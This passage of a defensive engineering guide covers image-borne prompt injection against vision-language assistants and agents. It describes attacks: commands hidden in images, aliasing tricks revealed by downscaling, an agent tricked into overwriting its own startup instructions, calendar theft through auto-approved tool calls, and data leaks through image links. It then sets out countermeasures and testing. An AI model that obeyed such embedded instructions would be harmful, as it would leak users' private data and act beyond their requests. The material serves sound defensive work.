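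Liu and colleagues also found that the protection was incomplete. Qwen3-VL-8B still obeyed 78% of image commands to replace its whole answer with a fixed phrase. Larger type and higher resolution each raised that model's obedience by more than 25 percentage points. An attacker who could try eight different commands made image commands almost as effective as text commands against Qwen3-VL-8B, and against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for two of three kinds of command, but not against GPT-5-nano.

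Zhang, Baroian and colleagues compare the same instruction as text and as an image. Their findings are compatible with *Repeat-After-Me*, where images hijacked leading models about half the time or more, because an instruction can be weaker in an image than in text and still work often. They say their method offers no protection when the untrusted content is already an image. Its advantage may also shrink, because training three open models to follow harmless instructions in pictures raised the success of image attacks by 13 to 19 percentage points. Training models to operate screens may unintentionally have the same effect.

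Images can also strengthen an attack made through text. Chen and colleagues attacked a simulated version of the agent OpenClaw that received messages from a public chat channel. Text alone never worked against GPT-5.5, but text combined with an image worked in 90% of cases. The rendering studies suggest that a service that receives images shouldn't assume that turning a picture into free text for the main model makes it safer.

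### Asking the user before acting

Since some instructions will reach the model and some models will follow them, a service also has to limit what the model can do. Trail of Bits recommends that text in an image never start a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation. The calendar theft through Gemini CLI depended on tool calls being approved automatically.

Confirmation works only if people can tell what they are approving. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the expense assistant. A user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but an injected note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into the report. The user then sees a prompt to approve sending report.csv to the auditor, which looks harmless.

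They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| The action, the user's original limits and a log of events | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
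| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

Better information clearly helped, though the difference between the last two rows is small enough to be chance. For the receipt, a better prompt than "Allow email?" would say that the assistant is about to send the December calendar to an outside address, although the user asked only for an expense claim. The software should build this message from the actual tool call, since a model under an attacker's influence might describe the email misleadingly.

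The main objection is approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term for people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying attention. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. In Anthropic's 2026 study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

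The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study did better even with the worst prompt, probably because judging requests was their whole task. An employee filing expenses is more like the coding testers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of real trouble with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt hadn't explained what the command would do.

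Requests for confirmation therefore have to be rare. Reading a receipt or drafting a claim shouldn't trigger one, but sending data outside the company, paying someone or deleting files should. People do think about some questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

An automated check can take over much of the routine work. Anthropic's version blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the coding study. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the commands weren't instructions from images, but the check did far better than human review. The approval software must also be secure, because Trail of Bits has bypassed the human approval step in three agent platforms.

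### Fewer permissions while an untrusted image is present

A service can also withdraw tools as soon as an untrusted image enters the conversation. When the receipt arrives, the expense software might block the calendar and outgoing email, and let the model only draft a claim. An instruction to send the calendar then fails even if the model follows it. Blocking either tool would be enough, because the theft requires the calendar tool to read the data and the email tool to send it.

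The software has to enforce the rule against calling tools that the user hasn't asked for. Chen and colleagues put this rule in GPT-5.5's prompt, and 46% of the attacks still worked. If the software had refused to run those tools, it wouldn't have mattered whether the model followed the prompt.

The restriction should last as long as the image, or any text derived from it, remains in the conversation. It should also cover the agent's own notes and settings. In the OpenClaw attack, the agent overwrote a file that the program loads into its main instructions at every launch, so the attacker's sentence could carry over into later conversations.

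Restricting the assistant's actions can also hinder legitimate requests, such as when an employee uploads a receipt and asks the assistant to email it to an accountant. The software can handle this by taking the address from the employee's typed message or contacts and allowing one email to that address. This is harder when the address appears only on the receipt, because the software then has to ask the employee or check the address against a source that the attacker doesn't control.

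### Separating the model that reads from the one that acts

A stricter design uses two models, an idea that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A planner receives the user's request and controls the tools, while the image goes only to a quarantined reader that has no tools. For the receipt, the planner writes a short program that asks the reader for the date and total, then files a claim with those values. Ordinary software runs the program. The sentence about the calendar reaches only the reader, which can't send email or add a step to the program.

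*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states the guarantee formally. Because the plan is fixed, untrusted content can affect a run only through the values the plan uses. An attacker might still do harm through those values, for example by making the reader report a total of 480 instead of 48. CaMeL, a system described in *CaMeLoT* (2026), labels each value with its origin and checks a policy at every tool call. An expense policy might allow a total from an image in a draft claim but never in a payment.

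Such isolation can make an assistant much less useful. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, applied it to agents that operate a computer through screenshots. The planner had to write a complete plan, with alternatives for whatever might appear, before receiving any information from the screen. At best, the agents kept 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could also steer an agent between branches of its plan, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice that the plan included closing.

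*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes an agent that recovers much of the lost usefulness. Its planner receives a screenshot with everything masked except the regions that fixed rules identify as trustworthy, such as menus. The agent completed 86.2% of one set of tasks, compared with 18.5% for Foerster and colleagues' design. No attack succeeded against the agent.

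Seip and colleagues also show why restricting the reader to a certain type of answer isn't enough. An attacker can still choose a web address or number in the right format, and even a yes or no can make the plan follow the wrong branch. Their software therefore uses trusted sources to work out the expected answer before comparing it with the reader's, so the attacker can make the check fail but can't choose a value that passes. An expense system could do the same by comparing the receipt's total with the company's card statement. A person would need to check cash receipts, which have no such record.

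Some tasks don't fit this design. A user may upload a screenshot of installation steps and ask the assistant to follow them. In that case, the text in the image has to determine what the assistant does. The service can show the user the proposed steps and ask for approval, or decline the task.

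## Putting the steps in order and testing the result

A service can use every defence described so far and still fail if its checks examine a different version of the picture from the one the model receives. To prevent this, every check of what an image shows, every preview and every log must use the exact pixels that the model will receive. The service finishes all its changes, writes one final file, and gives that file to the text checker, the user's screen, the log and the model.

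Software can enforce the rule by comparing hashes. The text checker attaches the hash of the file it approved. Just before calling the model, the service hashes the file it is about to send and stops if the two hashes differ.

Some checks also need other versions of the image. File validation has to run on the upload, and a detector for text that appears after shrinking has to compare the image at several sizes. The service can refuse an image based on these checks, but it should approve one only after checking the final file.

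### Two ways to break the rule

A service might run OCR on an upload of 4,000 by 4,000 pixels, find no words, and then shrink the image to 1,000 by 1,000 by nearest-neighbour resampling. If the image contains an aliasing attack, its letters become readable only after the image shrinks, so the model reads an instruction that OCR missed. If the service shrinks the image first, OCR can read the letters and has only a sixteenth as many pixels to process.

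The rule can also fail after a correct check. A screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels fits Anthropic's high-resolution tier, so a service might check it, preview it and send it at that size. If someone later switches the service to a cheaper model on the standard tier, Anthropic says its software would shrink the same screenshot to 1,456 by 819 pixels, and nobody would have checked that version. Shrinking by a factor of 1.3 gives an attacker little to exploit, but the preview and the log would no longer match what the model receives, and larger images would shrink more.

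Anthropic's "error" setting would catch this mistake. It doesn't turn off orientation correction, but a rebuilt file has no orientation tag to apply.

Agents that take their own screenshots need the same care. Anthropic rejects oversized images from its computer-use and browser tools, so the developer's software has to shrink them and should then check the shrunken copy.

### A receipt assistant that can send email

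The following design is for the expense assistant, which runs on a Claude model in the high-resolution tier. The limits are reasonable for phone photos of receipts, but another company might choose different ones.

1. Accept only JPEG and PNG files, and stop any upload that exceeds 15 MB. The company's app converts HEIC photos on the phone, so the server needs only two decoders.
2. Read the header and refuse an image with a side shorter than 200 pixels or longer than 6,000, or with more than 25 million pixels in total. A 24-megapixel phone photo fits. These limits also keep the scaling ratio in step 5 below 2.7.
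3. Decode the file in an isolated process, with 500 MB of memory and five seconds of processor time. The largest permitted image needs about 100 MB at four bytes a pixel, so few genuine photos should fail.
4. Turn the picture upright, convert it to sRGB and flatten it onto white. A separate program extracts the photo's date, and the original goes into storage that the model's tools can't open.
5. Shrink the picture once, by area averaging, to the size given by Anthropic's published rule. A 24-megapixel photo becomes 2,212 by 1,659 pixels. This takes 4,740 tokens, about three times as many as on the standard tier, but receipts contain small print.
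6. Save the result as a JPEG at quality 90 with full colour detail, because a PNG could exceed Anthropic's file limit. This is the final file.
7. Run OCR on the final file twice, the second time with faint contrasts exaggerated. Mark any words that appear only in the second reading, but don't refuse the image, since faded receipts will often have some.
8. Show the employee the final file. Ask a question about it only if step 7 marked something.
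9. Send the file, with the "error" setting, to a reader model that has no tools. The reader returns the date, currency, total and supplier, and ordinary software checks their format and compares the total with the card statement.
10. Let the assistant email the claim to the accounts department. For any other address, show the employee the recipient and contents and ask for approval. Block the calendar while the receipt is in the conversation.
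11. Log the final file and its hash, the model's name, the software versions and every tool call.

The cheap checks still come first, and OCR comes after the JPEG step because compression changes the pixels too.

A clearly printed request for the employee's calendar would pass steps 1 to 7, and the employee might not notice it in step 8. But the reader can't act on it, and the assistant can't open the calendar. An attacker could still make the reader report a false total, which would be hard to catch on a cash receipt.

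### A photo captioner without tools

An app that only writes captions for photos can be simpler. It keeps the file limits, isolated decoding and rebuild, but shrinks each photo to 1,024 pixels on the longer side and saves it at quality 75. A typical photo then takes 1,036 tokens. The app doesn't need approval prompts, and screening every photo for instructions would probably cause more trouble than it prevented.

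The remaining danger is a false caption. Nagaraja and colleagues wrote instructions in neon purple across the middle of ordinary photos, telling the model to ignore the picture and output something else. The attack succeeded in 73 to 100% of tests, depending on which of twelve wordings they used. A sighted user would notice the purple text, but a blind user who relies on the captions wouldn't. The app could run OCR separately and add a fixed notice when a photo contains writing.

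A captioner can also leak data without any tools. OWASP describes an attack in which hidden instructions make a model insert an image link into its answer. The link's web address contains text from the private conversation, so the user's browser sends that text to the attacker when it loads the image. The app should therefore display captions as plain text, without links or embedded images.

### A viewer that cannot lose detail

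A map archive can't shrink a map without making some place names unreadable. It has to accept larger files, give the decoder more memory, and avoid lossy compression. It can then cut the map into tiles. A map of 9,000 by 9,000 pixels makes 25 tiles of 1,800 by 1,800, which together take 105,625 tokens on Claude's high-resolution tier, compared with 4,761 for a single shrunken copy. The tiles should overlap slightly so that no name is cut in half, which adds more tokens. The archive may also have to send the tiles in batches, because Anthropic sets a stricter size limit for requests with many images.

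It is usually better to send only the part of the map the user has open at full size. That costs much less, and the user is already looking at the pixels the model will receive.

A hospital can do the same with a CT scan and a model built to interpret scans. A radiologist sees only part of the scan's 4,096 brightness levels at a time. If the radiologist selects a range of 256 levels or fewer, the service can convert that view to 8 bits without merging any levels, and give the model the same view. The original stays unchanged for measurements.

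Because such a viewer does so little cleaning, its model should have only read-only tools, limited to the current map or patient's record.

| Step | Services | Threat stopped | Threat left | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File limits and isolated decoding | All three | Decompression bombs, most harm from decoder flaws | Anything in the picture | Some refused files, slower decoding |
| Rebuilding the file | All three | Metadata, extra frames, transparency tricks | Anything in the pixels | No signed provenance in the model's copy |
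| One resize by area averaging | Receipts, captions | Aliasing attacks | Coarse letters | Fine detail |
| Full-size tiles or views | Viewer | Text that appears only after shrinking | Small or faint print | Many more tokens |
| JPEG compression | Receipts, captions | Lowest-bit data, some perturbations | Readable text, adapted perturbations | Thin lines and pencil |
| OCR and preview | Receipts | Some faint text | Clear print that nobody reads | Delay, extra questions |
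| Separate reader and email approval | Receipts | Most emails that an attacker wants | False totals | Follow-up questions, some extra clicks |
| No tools, plain-text output | Captions | Harmful actions, leaks through links | False captions | No links in captions |
| Read-only tools | Viewer | Changes to records, outgoing messages | False answers | No automatic filing |

### A fixed set of test files

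A team should build a set of test files, with at least one for each hiding place, and run them through the software after every change. Each file can hide the same harmless nonsense word, so a program can search for it. Each should also have an otherwise identical copy without the word, to reveal checks that react to the background rather than the word.

| Hiding place | Test file | Required result |
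|---|---|---|
| Data outside the picture | The word in a caption, a thumbnail and an attached archive | No trace of it in the final file |
| Other frames | A GIF with the word only in its second frame | No trace of it in the final file |
| Orientation | An arrow stored sideways, with a tag that turns it upright | The arrow points up |
| Transparency | PNGs with the word in invisible colours, one for each way of storing transparency | The picture matches a viewer with a white background |
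| Aliasing | Images that reveal the word when a particular method shrinks them | The word stays unreadable |
| Coarse letters | The word built into a picture of leaves | The service marks it or shows it in the preview |
| Faint text | The word at several contrasts | The service marks it |
| Clear print | An instruction to email a test address | No email leaves |

For the aliasing row, Trail of Bits' Anamorpher can make files for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resampling, and developers can add their own resizing methods.

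Most of these tests don't need a model, so they are quick and give the same result each time. Tests with a model need repeating because their results vary from run to run. They should record separately whether the instruction reached the final file, whether the model read it, whether the model attempted the tool call, and whether the software carried it out. If no email is sent, the team can then tell which defence stopped it.

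Published studies define a successful attack differently. In their tool-call tests, Chen and colleagues didn't count responses where the model only said it would make the call or wrote Python code for it, because neither starts an action. This is a good measure of immediate harm, but a model that says it will email a stranger has still accepted the instruction, and the team should record that as a warning.

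Several published test sets cover agents. *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026) has fixed attack images in five domains, as well as interactive tests that score where the model tries to click without checking whether the click had any effect. It also describes two other sets. VPI-Bench places instructions in web pages and app screens, with 306 cases on five platforms, and WASP separates an attacker's partial progress from a completed attack. These sets are useful for the clear-print row, but a team still has to make its own files for metadata, transparency and orientation.

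There is also little official guidance on images. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* lists 32 tests, including ones for indirect prompt injection, resource exhaustion and the limits on an agent's behaviour, but none of their titles mentions images. The US National Security Agency published guides to inspecting and sanitising JPEG files in 2012, GIF in 2015, TIFF in 2017 and PNG in 2018. All four guides predate today's vision-language models, so they are more likely to help with the structure of a file than with instructions in the picture.

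The most relevant recent advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends controls at every point where information enters or leaves an agent, including pre-processing, but describes input controls as only a partial solution. It refers readers to documents such as *Zero Trust Architecture*, from the US standards institute NIST, for general security principles. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. By that standard, it would be hard to justify giving a receipt assistant access to calendars.

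### Accuracy, delay and attackers who adapt

The clean test images should come from real use, with the users' permission, and include difficult ones such as faded receipts, pencilled tips, foreign scripts and invoices that say "please pay within 30 days". The team runs the actual task on each image with and without cleaning and compares the answers one by one, because totals can mislead. If the assistant reads 960 of 1,000 receipts correctly without cleaning and 955 with it, the cleaning may have spoiled 5 receipts and helped none, or spoiled 25 and helped 20. The 25 might all have handwritten tips, a problem the team could fix.

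Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *AVERT*, offer a good model for measuring both sides. They tested a defence that removes unusual patterns from a model's internal values when its answer depends on them. They used four kinds of image attack and thirteen sets of ordinary tasks, including documents and charts. They point out that a defence could stop every attack by changing every answer, or keep all the model's usefulness by doing nothing, so they combine the two measures:

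F = 2 × P × U / (P + U)

P is the percentage of attacks stopped and U is the percentage of usefulness kept. The combined score is useful for ranking defences, but a team should also look at P and U separately, because different defences can get the same score. A defence with P = 100 and U = 90 scores 94.7, and so does one with P = 90 and U = 100. The second is better for a receipt assistant with strict limits on email, because misread receipts are its more common problem.

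The team should also measure delay while the service is busy, recording both the typical time and the time for the slowest 1% of images, since OCR takes longer on pages with a lot of text.

Testing on a fixed set of files shows little about how the defence would perform against someone who has studied it. Testers playing the attacker should have the code, the detector's thresholds and the final file for each attempt, and enough time to improve on their failures, because weak attacks make any defence look good. In Chen and colleagues' work, starting each search from a better first instruction raised the attack's average success rate from 8.7% to 31.7%. The team should also set thresholds on one group of images and test on another, as Zhao and colleagues did with ScaleGuard. It should then fix the weaknesses the testers found and repeat the tests.

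### What error rates mean at scale

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low. But suppose a service receives one million uploads a day, of which 100 are hostile:

(1,000,000 − 100) × 0.01 = 9,999 false alarms

If the detector catches 90 of the 100 attacks, it flags 10,089 images, fewer than 1% of them hostile. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take 84 hours a day, or more than ten full-time reviewers. For half of the flagged images to be hostile, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one in 11,000. Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce false positives, but by less than multiplying their error rates suggests, because the same faded receipt may trigger both.

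Small tests can't show that a detector is this accurate. ScaleGuard's test, with no rejections among 70 clean images, is an example. If the true rate is p, the chance of no rejections among n images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves reasonably plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/70) ≈ 0.042

At a million clean images a day, a rate of 4.2% would mean about 42,000 false alarms. If a detector raises no false alarms in a test, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean images tested. To support a claim of 1% or less, it would have to pass 299 clean images without an error. For a claim of one in 10,000 or less, it would need to pass about 30,000. Even then, the result would apply only to images like those in the test.

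The same arithmetic applies to attacks. If 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%, and a real attacker can try more than 100 times.

### What to do with a rejected image

How many false alarms a service can tolerate depends on what it does with the flagged images. *AVERT*'s detector was set to flag about 5% of harmless answers, which would be far too many if the service refused to answer each time. But Nguyen and colleagues have the model write a new answer instead, so most users would lose little.

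For the receipt assistant, the best response to a suspicious image is usually to process it without tools. The model drafts the claim, and the employee checks and sends it. Ten thousand false alarms then result in ten thousand extra clicks instead of refusals. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends that agents keep some of their functions when others fail, and that they stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. Human review suits the few cases where an error would be costly, such as a large payment to a new supplier. The reviewer should see the final file with the suspicious words marked.

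If a file is too large or in the wrong format, the service should tell the user exactly what is wrong and how to fix it: "This image is 9,000 by 9,000 pixels. The limit is 6,000 on each side. Please upload a smaller copy or crop it to the part you need." The new file must go through every step from the beginning.

An error message about suspicious content should not include the detector's score, because an attacker could use it to improve an image one attempt at a time. The user should get a general explanation, a reference number and a way to ask for review. The service should also limit repeated attempts from one account. If a cleaning step fails, the service must never use the original file instead.

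### Testing again after a change

A new version of an image library can change its default resampling method or the way it handles transparency. The team should pin the version of each library and run the crafted files through the new version before updating. It can also compare the new final files with stored ones. A difference of one brightness level may be harmless rounding, but a larger one needs an explanation. These tests should finish within minutes, because decoders often need urgent security fixes and a slow test would delay them.

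Providers can change how they resize images even if the service's own software stays the same. Anthropic's token-counting service applies the "error" setting without running the model, which allows a cheap daily test. On the high-resolution tier, an image of 1,932 by 1,932 pixels needs 4,761 patches and should pass, while one of 1,960 by 1,960 needs 4,900 and should fail. If either result changes, the limits have changed. With other providers, a team can track the number of tokens charged for a fixed test image, which will often change if the provider starts resizing it differently.

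A new model also needs new tests, even if the pixels stay the same, because it may read fainter text or follow instructions that the old model ignored. Between tests, it helps to monitor the share of images that the service rejects each day. A sudden tripling could mean that an attack is under way or that a popular phone has started saving photos differently.
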